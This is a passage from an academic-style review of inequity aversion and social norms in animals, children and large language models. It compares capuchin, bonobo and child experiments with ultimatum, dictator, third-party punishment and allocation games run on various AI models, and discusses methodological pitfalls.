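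Oberliessen and Kalenscher object that a chimpanzee disappointed in the experimenter might still feel unfairly treated, and might simply blame the experimenter instead of the other chimpanzee. They would count that as a form of inequity aversion. It seems better to distinguish a grievance about being treated worse than someone could have treated you from one about being treated worse than someone else, since a child with no siblings can feel the first kind.

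Researchers also disagree about what the capuchins knew. Some of the monkeys had served as partners and eaten grapes, so going back to cucumber might have frustrated them. Brosnan and de Waal reanalysed some of their data and found no sign of this. Accounts even differ on whether the grapes were in view in the equity condition. Radovanović and colleagues write that they were absent, while Oberliessen and Kalenscher cite a later paper in which de Waal's group reported that they were equally visible in both conditions. If the grapes were absent, the equity and inequity conditions also differed in whether the monkeys could see a grape.

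### What the pooled data show

Most of these experiments used few animals. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues obtained the original records from 23 of 30 eligible papers, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. Five of those animals, all female capuchins, came from the 2003 study. With the individual records, the researchers could classify every study's conditions in the same way and analyse them together, which is more informative than averaging the published results.

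They marked a condition as unequal if a partner got better food, or the same food for less effort. Separately, they marked it as disappointing if an experimenter handled a better food than the subject's, or a partner ate one. Each of their three statistical models then had this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β·C + adjustments for the species, the study and the animal

Here p is the probability that the subject refuses, a sets the usual rate of refusal, and C is 1 if the condition has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of refusing, so a β of 0 means the feature makes no difference, and a positive β means more refusals. The adjustments let both the usual rate and the effect of the feature vary, so that a few unusual animals or one large study can't easily produce an overall effect.

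The first model tested whether animals refuse more in unequal conditions. Across all species, the odds of refusing were about 29 per cent higher in unequal conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant (β = 0.257, p = 0.09). Even a significant difference would have been ambiguous, because the animals in unequal conditions usually also saw better food.

In the second model, C stood for disappointment, which was associated with odds about 67 per cent higher (β = 0.513, p = 0.03). This result alone doesn't settle the matter, because the disappointing conditions included those in which a partner got the better food.

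The third model addressed the ambiguity by comparing only conditions in which better food appeared, to test whether it mattered that a partner benefited. It used the 17 studies with suitable controls, which covered 244 animals. The estimated effect was close to zero (β = −0.001, p = 0.99), so on average a partner's better treatment added nothing to the effect of seeing better food.

This removes much of the support for inequity aversion in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval in the third model runs from −0.392 to 0.347, so the data are compatible with odds about 40 per cent higher. For capuchins alone, the estimate was 0.332, from three studies and 30 monkeys, with an interval from −0.156 to 0.830. That isn't evidence that capuchins mind unequal treatment, but it doesn't rule it out either. Ritov and colleagues published their plan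 for the first model before they collected the data, but added the second and third as exploratory analyses.

Their selection of studies also limits the findings, because they included only tasks in which an animal accepts or rejects an offer. This excluded all the studies of dogs, which usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it stops, and which have often reported inequity aversion. It also excluded tasks in which an animal chooses between an equal and an unequal division. Those tasks avoid the problem that refusing cucumber widens the gap between the animals' rewards, and Oberliessen and Kalenscher list several positive results from them, including some with rats. The seven missing papers matter less, because only one reported a positive finding. Since only two of the studies used a machine, we can't use the pooled data to distinguish disappointment about food from disappointment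 in the experimenter.

### The bonobo study

Radovanović and colleagues published their positive result for bonobos a few months later. In their first experiment, six bonobos exchanged tokens while buckets of good and poor food stood in view in every condition. The researchers pooled these results with those of an earlier experiment of the same design, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange a token were about 3.25 times higher when the partner got the same food than when the partner got something better.

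The buckets ruled out the sight of good food as an explanation. But the experimenter picked up a grape and handed it over only in the unequal condition, which might have raised the subject's hopes or made the experimenter seem mean. So the second experiment repeated the machine test, with three bonobos served by a person and three by a machine. Subjects refused most often when the machine gave a partner the better food. Inequity aversion predicts this result, which is hard to explain as disappointment in a person. But inequity aversion also predicts more refusals when a person favours the partner, and the researchers found no such increase. They write that they have no plausible explanation for this.

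The result comes from only six animals, so it is weak evidence, but it fits neither explanation fully, which is a reason to keep the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) still presents inequity aversion in animals as disputed.

### Children in the same kind of test

The controls that weakened the case for monkeys also produce surprising results in humans. In *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) tested children aged four to nine in parks around Boston. An experimenter put sweets on two trays, one for the deciding child and one for another child. The deciding child could pull a green handle to give both children their sweets, or a red one to leave both with none.

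In the first experiment, with 124 pairs, the experimenter chose half of the divisions and a deck of cards determined the rest. Children rejected a division of one sweet for themselves and four for the other child about equally often either way, so they don't seem to have been trying to get a better deal from the experimenter. In the second experiment, 201 children played without a partner, and the sweets on the far tray went back into the bag. Children of all ages still often gave up their one sweet when four lay on the far tray, but they did so more often when there was a partner.

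Disappointment therefore explains part of what looks like a sense of fairness in children, just as it might in monkeys. (Adults also turn down some unfair offers that come from a computer.) But children refused more often when they had a partner, while a partner made no detectable difference in the pooled animal data. The social effect was clearest when the child would get more than the partner, where disappointment can't explain a refusal. Eight- and nine-year-olds often refused four sweets for themselves and one for the other child, but almost never did so when playing alone.

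Judging by these results, many of the children would fail a test that required them to refuse unequal offers only when somebody else benefits. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of combining human-centred definitions of mental abilities with an exaggerated idea of how well humans do (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*). A fair test puts people through the same controls as the animal or machine, and compares its behaviour with what people actually do.

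### Looking for norms before minds

A monkey could dislike getting less than its neighbour without belonging to a group that has any norm about sharing, so whether animals have norms is a separate question. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) takes the sceptical position that nothing in other primates resembles a norm. Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why low-ranking chimpanzees don't take food from high-ranking ones. In an experiment the paper describes, chimpanzees retaliated when they lost their own food, but dominant chimpanzees did not punish a thief who took another chimpanzee's food, even if the victim was a relative.

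How much that experiment matters depends on what one thinks norms require. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity* (2024), point out that some theorists treat the urge to punish on behalf of others as part of the human capacity for norms, while others treat it as a separate mechanism. On the second view, animals might have norms without ever punishing on another's behalf. Researchers have also reported such punishment in chimpanzees, vervet monkeys and cleaner fish. Cleaner fish work in pairs, eating parasites off larger fish, and the male chases the female if she eats the larger fish's mucus instead. He may well be protecting his own next meal, so it is unclear how far he is acting on the larger fish's behalf.

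Westra and colleagues, a group that includes Brosnan, propose that researchers identify normative regularities before asking what happens in each animal's mind. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". Possible examples include the tools that different chimpanzee communities prefer and the foods that groups of vervet monkeys eat. To identify one, researchers would establish that members of a community behave alike and that their social behaviour keeps the pattern going.

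The study of animal culture is one possible model for research on norms in AI systems. In the 1990s sceptics held that culture requires teaching and imitation, so traditions that animals pick up in other ways didn't count. Researchers made progress once they defined traditions by observable behaviour, and they have since reported cultural practices in species as different as chimpanzees and fruit flies. They also found that several kinds of learning can sustain a tradition, which they might have missed had they required imitation from the start.

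The difficult part is showing that social behaviour maintains the pattern. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, vervet monkeys would show a basic, unspoken kind of normativity if newcomers to a group adopted its food preferences *because* the other monkeys rewarded the usual choice or punished a different one. But the group would look the same to an observer if newcomers copied what they saw or found that the local food tasted better. Researchers would have to find out whether newcomers still conform when no other monkey reacts to what they eat.

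This approach is close to that of Leibo and colleagues, who define norms by patterns of sanctioning. Researchers could use it to study groups of interacting language models without first deciding whether a model has beliefs or feelings. But finding a normative regularity would support a claim only about the group. It would not show that any member follows a norm for the reasons people do, since such a regularity could exist among agents who conform only from fear. The approach also has little application to a single chatbot answering a single user, where there may be no community to maintain a regularity.

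### What carries over to language models

Psychologists traditionally choose between explanations of animal behaviour using Morgan's canon, Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 proposal that we should not explain an action by a higher mental capacity if a lower one is enough. In the capuchin case, the canon seems to favour disappointment over an objection to unequal treatment. As Ritov and colleagues point out, to object to unequal treatment a monkey has to keep track of how the experimenter treats both monkeys, compare the two, and grasp that the experimenter could have treated them alike. But it isn't obvious which explanation requires the lower capacity. Oberliessen and Kalenscher note that disappointment in the experimenter is demanding too, because the animal must realise that the person could have done better.

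It is hard to say which processes count as higher or lower in a language model. A person who refuses $2 out of $10 is far more likely to be offended than to be recalling the average result of hundreds of published experiments. For a model trained on those publications, recall may well be easier. We therefore can't use Morgan's canon to choose between recall and sensitivity to fairness as explanations for Mistral's refusals. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about animal research that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". That seems right here too. Researchers should find a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices, rather than assume the less flattering one.

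The empty cage suggests one such situation, in which a model can accept or refuse 2 points. In one version, another player gets 8 points if the model accepts. In a second, the 8 points go to nobody. If the model refuses equally often in both, it is probably reacting to the contrast between a small number and a large one. If it refuses more often when another player benefits, it is at least responding to who gets what. A third version could give the model 8 points and the other player 2, since refusals of an advantage were the clearest social result with children.

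### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Scientists have also wrongly concluded that animals lack an ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a test of whether dogs understand that a hidden object still exists. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, but later work suggested that the container had distracted them. Tests with other designs indicate that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

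Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily accept that language models can perform well without competence, but tend to neglect the possibility that they fail despite having it. They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight", because researchers overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

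In one of their examples, researchers test a model's grammar either by asking it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking to which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because the first requires an explicit judgment about grammar as well as sensitivity to it. Another example is a study in which people seemed to handle complicated nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

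A study of fairness could go wrong in the same way if the human players got practice rounds and the models got a single paragraph of rules. But the distinction between performance and competence fits some of these questions better than others. The question of which norm a group enforces has a correct answer, and a model can miss it because it lacks the ability or because an obstacle keeps it from using that ability. An ultimatum game has no correct minimum offer, so GPT-5 mini doesn't fail at the game when it accepts almost anything, and it would be odd to say that it has a hidden competence for refusing. It could still have a preference that shows up only under other conditions, which is a reason to vary the conditions before concluding that it has none.

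Crediting a system with an ability it lacks is just as easy. Voudouris and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner. They compare him to image-recognition networks that identify objects very accurately until someone alters the picture in a way people can't see. They propose that AI researchers adopt the habits of comparative psychology, which has had to guard against both errors for a century. Their article is short and programmatic, so it doesn't provide a set of tests.

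Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends estimating a system's underlying ability, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve, because a percentage score depends on how hard the items are. He also warns that a test that works for one kind of subject may not work for another. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. In a fairness experiment, following Burden's advice would mean reporting how a model's choices change with the size of the gap, what it gives up by refusing and who benefits, which would be much more informative than reporting that it refused 60 per cent of unfair offers.

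Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it doesn't work as humans do. Their example is a network that has learned a general method of addition different from ours. That network can add, unlike one that has only memorised a table of sums. The same reasoning supports keeping the functional claim about fairness separate from the same-mechanism claim.

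### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Researchers can start a language model afresh for every trial, whereas an animal may get full, get bored or remember having played the other role. But running one model thousands of times does not produce thousands of subjects. The 50 answers that Araujo and Uhlig collected for each version of their question are more like 50 trials with the same monkey. Ritov and colleagues had over 60,000 observations and still had to account for their coming from 302 animals in 18 species. For a claim about language models in general, the number of models matters more than the number of runs, and models from the same developer may resemble each other much as members of a species do.

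Bonobos are among our closest living relatives, so if they react to unequal treatment as we do, both species may have inherited the reaction from a common ancestor. That would be some evidence that the same mechanism produces it in both. But a language model is trained on human writing, so its answers are likely to resemble ours whatever process produces them.

The most serious difference between testing animals and testing AI systems is that an AI system may already know about the experiment. A large language model has very probably been trained on descriptions of Brosnan and de Waal's capuchin experiment, the objections to it and the controls that followed. The capuchins did not know what the researchers hoped to find, or that monkeys are supposed to throw the cucumber. Clever Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer, but a model may have learned the expected answer months before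 the test.

Controls from animal research are harder to interpret when the subject is a model that may have read about them. A chimpanzee that refuses food from a person but not from a machine can't be doing so because it knows which explanation that result would support. If a model refused 2 points when another player got 8, but accepted them when nobody got the 8, it might be sensitive to inequality between players, or it might have learned from articles like that of Ritov and colleagues that a creature with a sense of fairness should behave this way. Adding more of the classic controls wouldn't help much, since the model may have read about those too. Researchers would need situations whose results nobody has published, preferably with rules that people wouldn't expect, so that a model couldn't do well by repeating what humans usually do.

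## Fairness experiments with language models

Researchers have mostly used the classic money games to test whether language models are sensitive to fairness. These games have already produced plenty of human results for comparison.

### What people do

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, note that people usually offer about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game, where responders often reject offers below 20 per cent, and give less in the dictator game. Comparing the two games helps to separate generosity from strategy. Somebody who gives 40 per cent in both seems to care about what the other player gets, while somebody who offers 40 per cent in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game probably just wanted to avoid rejection.

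These averages depend on the set-up. In 2011, Andersen and colleagues reported an experiment in villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. The average offer was only 19 per cent, probably partly because of the instructions. To get low offers, the researchers pointed out that a responder who wanted money should accept anything, and advised proposers to offer as little as possible. People respond to wording too, so a model that offers much less than 40 per cent may still be behaving like a person.

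### Six models, three patterns

Araujo and Uhlig, who measured Mistral's threshold of 46.7 per cent, also had their six models propose divisions. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI model. The table gives averages over all these versions and all four sums of money. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

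| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it offers close to half and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away much more than half. The same model can show different patterns in different versions of the game.

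The larger Llama model offered 44.1 per cent on average, much as people do, but its offers differed greatly depending on its role. For a sum of $10, Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself and about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Anyone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model shares people's preference for roughly even splits.

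A dislike of inequality, even a strong one, can't explain the altruistic pattern. Giving away $9 out of $10 costs the proposer money and leaves them $8 behind the responder, so under the Fehr–Schmidt formula it is always worse for the proposer than an even split that the responder would accept. The models' written reasons mostly present a generous offer as insurance against rejection. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI model, and called this fair.

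These offers are far larger than a proposer would need to make to guard against rejection. Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much a proposer lost compared with making the smallest offer that a model like itself would accept. When the larger Llama played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96 per cent of what it could have kept. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made some of them too accommodating, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. In a revised version of the paper, they call the models' reasoning puzzling.

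In four of the six models, offers also fell as the sum of money grew, as they did among the villagers in India. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by about 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, 9 for the larger one and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma's rose. The villagers were deciding about months of wages, whereas the models were responding only to a larger number in a prompt, so a system with nothing to gain or lose can evidently produce a humanlike response to stakes.

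The models also treated human and AI opponents very differently, which people don't seem to do. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) found that human participants generally played the same way against a person and an algorithm, although they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

All six of these models came out before 2026. In June 2026, *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) reported a replication with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five made average offers between 30 and 47 per cent, and the extreme patterns had disappeared. Offers were 4 to 25 percentage points higher when the responder was human. The minimum the chatbots would accept was 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person, and it fell as the sums grew.

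Gu concludes that repeated rounds of training on human feedback have led models to behave as if they *were* human. This goes well beyond the data. The offers show how five products behaved in one game, and they suggest that the wild offers of the earlier models are not typical of what most users meet. But the two experiments tested different models, and several of the earlier ones were small, so the change may have little to do with successive rounds of training. A chatbot could also raise its offers to people simply because it has learned that they reject low ones, and even a completely selfish player could use that knowledge of human fairness.

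### Do models offer more when the other player can refuse?

Polachek and colleagues ran the comparison that can separate these possibilities. They had ten models play both games with lightly adapted Indian instructions. They used five sums, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. They repeated each combination of game, sum and existing wealth 150 times, for a total of 3,000 queries per model.

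| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Which game brought the larger share? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Ultimatum |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Ultimatum |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Ultimatum (except at the largest sum) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Ultimatum |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Ultimatum |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | Dictator |
| GPT-4o | 34% | Dictator |
| GPT-4 | 23% | Dictator |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | Dictator |
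| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | Dictator |

*Average offers are for sums up to 20,000 rupees, the range that Andersen and colleagues used with people.*

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do. The other five gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Strategy can't explain this, because a dictator doesn't risk rejection, and plain generosity would lead to similar gifts in both games. A conscientious player might give more to someone who can't refuse, but people on average give less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models failed to grasp how the games differ.

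That may be right, but the prompts differed in more than the rules. Both included advice to give as little as possible. The ultimatum prompt also included a lengthy argument that the responder should accept any offer, then repeated the advice. A model that closely follows advice in its prompt might offer less in the ultimatum game for this reason alone. Running both games without any advice would show whether the reversal persists.

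DeepSeek-R1 had the clearest strategic pattern. As dictator, it almost always gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one published example, it wrote "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally". It then wrote that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 per cent, and considered whether a lower offer would be accepted.

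So models may recall published experiments, whatever part this played in Araujo and Uhlig's results. They need not simply copy what they recall. In this example, DeepSeek-R1 apparently used what it had read to predict when a responder would refuse, and tried to offer no more than necessary. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, but here it fits the choices in both games. The model's choices in the dictator game suggest that its more generous ultimatum offers depended on other people's sense of fairness, though we might have credited it with its own if we had seen only those offers.

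Every prompt also began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, so the experiment measured how models imitate people at least as much as how they would behave without that instruction. In a second version of the ultimatum game, the researchers added one sentence near the end of the prompt repeating the request, which raised the offers of seven models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already offering more than the Indian villagers, so the increase moved them further from the people they were meant to resemble.

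Nine of the ten models made less generous offers when assigned a wealth of 493 rupees, but Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth on people. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro made steadily smaller offers as the sum grew, and its offers were far below the human ones at every size. Claude Opus 4.1's average offer was close to the human average, but its offers rose and fell erratically with the size of the sum. Polachek and colleagues conclude that even the better models don't fully reproduce human behaviour, which makes them doubtful substitutes for human participants.

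### Weighing being behind against being ahead

Corazzini and colleagues used the Fehr–Schmidt formula to describe the choices of Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of the Gemma model above. The sums ran from 2 to 10, offers had to be whole numbers, and they repeated each version 100 times. They estimated α, the weight on having less than others, at about 0.454, and β, the weight on having more, at about 0.542.

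The formula's threshold for accepting a share, α/(1 + 2α), is 0.454/1.908, or about 24 per cent, so a responder with this α should refuse any smaller share.

Now suppose that a dictator divides a total of 1 and gives away a share g of up to half. The dictator keeps 1 − g and is ahead by 1 − 2g, so the utility is

(1 − g) − β(1 − 2g) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)g

Whether giving pays depends on 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, every gift lowers the dictator's utility, and the best choice is to give nothing. If β is above 0.5, every gift raises it until the shares are equal. Beyond that point the dictator would lose money and fall behind as well. Gemma's β of 0.542 therefore predicts an exactly even split, while a typical human value of 0.2 to 0.3 predicts a gift of nothing. (Many people do give something as dictators, partly because β varies from person to person, and partly because a formula made of straight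 lines can only recommend all or nothing.)

People usually have a larger α than β, so they mind being behind more than being ahead. Gemma's β is larger than its α. Corazzini and colleagues describe a model that tends not to take an unfair advantage but responds only weakly when someone else takes one. If this is right, the model does not share human inequity aversion, even though it has positive weights for both kinds of inequity.

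But the estimates fit the model's actual choices badly. Corazzini and colleagues report that Gemma accepted any positive offer, including 1 out of 10, which a 24 per cent threshold would rule out. By the same formula, a responder who accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. The smallest sums provided little information, because an offer of 1 out of 2 is already an even split.

The value of β is doubtful for another reason. Corazzini and colleagues derived it from ultimatum offers, and a proposer may offer half because they expect a smaller offer to be rejected, so β could partly measure caution rather than guilt about being ahead. The study did not test the prediction of an even split in the dictator game, and the results for DeepSeek-R1 show how wrong such a prediction could be. A better test might still find the reversal of α and β, since the low α probably reflects a real readiness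 to accept low offers, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Persona prompts made little difference here. When the researchers gave the players male or female names, average offers stayed between 46 and 48 per cent. This is some evidence that the offers are stable, but changing names is a much weaker test than telling a model to be selfish.

### Paying to punish a stranger

In the third-party punishment experiment in *Outraged AI*, an observer with no part in the division can pay to wipe out the dictator's earnings. The experiment is far larger than the others, with 4,068 model agents, 1,159 people and 796,100 decisions.

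The researchers created the 4,068 agents by giving 1,017 personas to each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each persona represented one participant in the main human study, with that person's age, gender and scores on traits such as sensitivity to injustice. The researchers ran the models in June and July 2025.

Each person or agent made 60 decisions, with divisions from 15:15 to 20:10 and a punishment cost of 0 to 9 points. Participants also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before and after each decision, using a scale from −100 to 100 for both.

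People punished more as the divisions became less equal and less as the cost rose. The models punished more often than people did, with odds about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed at about the same high level up to 20:10. They punished someone for taking one extra point, which a person might overlook, about as much as for taking five.

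The models were also less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more when punishing was more expensive. The two reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before answering) were more sensitive to cost than the other two, but still less sensitive than people.

The jump at 16:14 looks like the result of a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. The instructions may have suggested this rule, because they told the models that giving exactly 15 might indicate a fair distribution and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". The human participants had similar instructions and didn't react so sharply, so the wording can't be the whole explanation, though models may be more likely than people to treat a passing remark as a rule. It would be easy to test this by repeating the experiment without that wording.

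The lack of real stakes is a weaker explanation than it seems for the low sensitivity to cost. A model that pays 9 points loses nothing, but the human participants in the main study had little to lose either. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost them little more than one US cent, yet they still punished less as the price rose. The reasoning models also responded to the price, although it was imaginary for them, so a cost doesn't have to be real to affect behavior. People and models may differ instead because of what they learned before the experiment, since people have had a lifetime of practice in not wasting things.

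Removing the personas also made the models' combined pattern of feelings and choices less like the human one. The prompts had also told each agent to forget that it was an AI and to be a specific participant. The study therefore compares people with models acting as particular people, not with models as they answer by default.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same 60 decisions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and to 54 people for comparison in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. They report that the agents responded to the size of the inequality and to the cost of punishing. This is compatible with *Outraged AI*, where most models responded to cost, but only weakly. It isn't an independent confirmation, because the two papers share two authors and the agents again had personas.

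### Does asking about feelings reveal an emotion?

*Outraged AI* claims that emotion guides the models' decisions. In all four models, more unequal divisions went with more negative emotion ratings and more punishment. The researchers repeated the task without asking for ratings to test whether giving them affected punishment. Both people and models punished more when asked for the ratings. The increase was larger in the models than in people, except in o3-mini, where it was about the same.

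This shows that asking for a report changes what the model chooses, but not that the model had an emotion to report. Once the model has written a valence of −80, that number is part of the text it continues. In human writing, punishment often follows anger, so a network that has learned this pattern will tend to choose punishment next. The question also implies that feelings should matter to the decision. Neither effect requires the model to have had anything like anger before it answered.

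The pattern may also have come from the prompt. To illustrate the format, the prompt included a sample answer with a valence of −33, then a decision to punish, then a valence of 24, as if someone felt bad, punished and felt better. The researchers likewise found that in most of the models' answers, negative ratings went with punishment and the ratings improved afterwards. People show the same tendencies without an example, but we can't tell how much the sample influenced the models.

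The researchers included a control for the act of entering numbers. They had 66 people solve simple sums, such as 10 + 40, and mark the results on the same grid that others used to report their feelings. These people did not punish more than they had without the sums, so the content of the emotion report seems to matter for people. The description of the models' prompts mentions an arithmetic version, but the researchers report results only for people, so we don't know whether the models would have punished more after doing sums.

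Even a successful control would leave the main question open. If sums had no effect on the models, we would know that it matters what the number is about, but a learned association between angry words and punishment would produce the same result. *Outraged AI* argues that the manipulation rules out an association inherited from training text. This seems mistaken, because a request for feelings would activate such an association.

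Researchers could test whether a model's report drives its choice by writing the report themselves. For example, they could insert a valence of +50 after a 20:10 division. If the model then let the dictator keep the money, its choice would be following the written number, whatever state the division had produced. If it punished the dictator anyway, something other than the report would have to be responsible. Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, which avoids relying on reports.

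### Dividing things among other people

In the money games the model always plays for somebody, even if the money is imaginary. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) mostly asked models instead to decide how other people should share a set of objects. They took ten problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007, and posed each one 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. In most of the problems the decision-maker, human or machine, gets nothing, so the model's lack of a personal stake is much less of an obstacle to comparing it with people.

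A simple example of theirs has three objects and two people. The first person values the objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. These are three of the possible divisions:

- The first person gets the third object and the second person gets the first. Both receive a value of 35, but the remaining object goes to waste.
- The first person gets the first object and the second person gets the second. They receive 45 and 40, and neither would rather have what the other has. Again one object goes to waste.
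- The first person gets the first and third objects, and the second person gets the second. They receive 80 and 40, which is the highest possible total.

Hosseini and Khanna call the first division equitable, because it gives both people the same value, and the second envy-free. People often choose equitable divisions, even when this lowers the total. In one of the ten problems, 32.6 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division, their most common answer. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. In another problem, people and models could use a small amount of money to even things out. The perfectly equal division was chosen by 55.1 per cent of people, and it made up 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

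The models are unlikely to have simply recalled these answers. The questionnaire had been in print for years, and a model that reproduced its results would have looked much more human. GPT-4o may still favour equality in some settings. When Hosseini and Khanna offered it a menu of divisions, it picked the perfectly equal one more than 80 per cent of the time, in the same problem where it had produced that division only once without a menu. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed in the same way, but Gemini and Llama still almost never picked the equal division.

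The models' explanations suggest a reason for the difference. They often gave each object to whoever valued it most, which produces a high total value but rarely equality. Finding the equal division requires searching through combinations and sometimes throwing an object away. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o still found such a division only about 17 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's low figure therefore probably reflects difficulty in finding the division more than indifference to it, which is the kind of obstacle that the distinction between performance and competence is meant to identify.

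The menu also limits what the answers show about the models' preferences. Most of its options came from the divisions that people had chosen most often, and a list may make equality easier to notice. When the researchers told the models how many people had chosen each option, the models' favourite changed. Their answers also changed with the prompt template and with the order in which the prompt listed the objects or the people. In a problem with the same structure where the decision-maker was one of the recipients, people's answers stayed much the same, but the models' answers changed. In further versions, the models sometimes favoured their own role and sometimes sacrificed it.

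Without a menu, the models most often chose divisions that wasted nothing, even when the shares were very unequal. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, similarly found that in other allocation problems, several models told to be fair tended to increase people's collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally.

This result is consistent with the even splits in the money games. In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so splitting it equally doesn't reduce what the group receives. In the allocation problems, equality usually means that somebody gets less and nobody gets more. Many people accept that loss, but most of these models did not, at least when they had to find the division themselves. An even split of a fixed sum is therefore weak evidence of inequity aversion, and experiments in which equality lowers the total are much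 more informative.

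## Experiments on learning and enforcing norms

Most norms don't involve dividing money, and people keep meeting new ones. Someone starting a job learns whether her colleagues greet each other in the lift and who may interrupt whom, mostly by watching them and noticing how they react to her. Researchers have tested several parts of this skill in AI systems. In the easiest tests, a model has to predict what people find appropriate. In harder ones, it has to use a norm when interpreting a request, work out an unfamiliar norm from other agents' reactions, or maintain a norm in a group.

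### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own ratings were further from the average than that. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer than at least 96 per cent of the participants, even when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' scale.

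This comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing in a lift may still know that most people do. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mainly report what they think the shared norm is. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, addressed the problem more directly by comparing six models with estimates from 320 people, and the models still did better.

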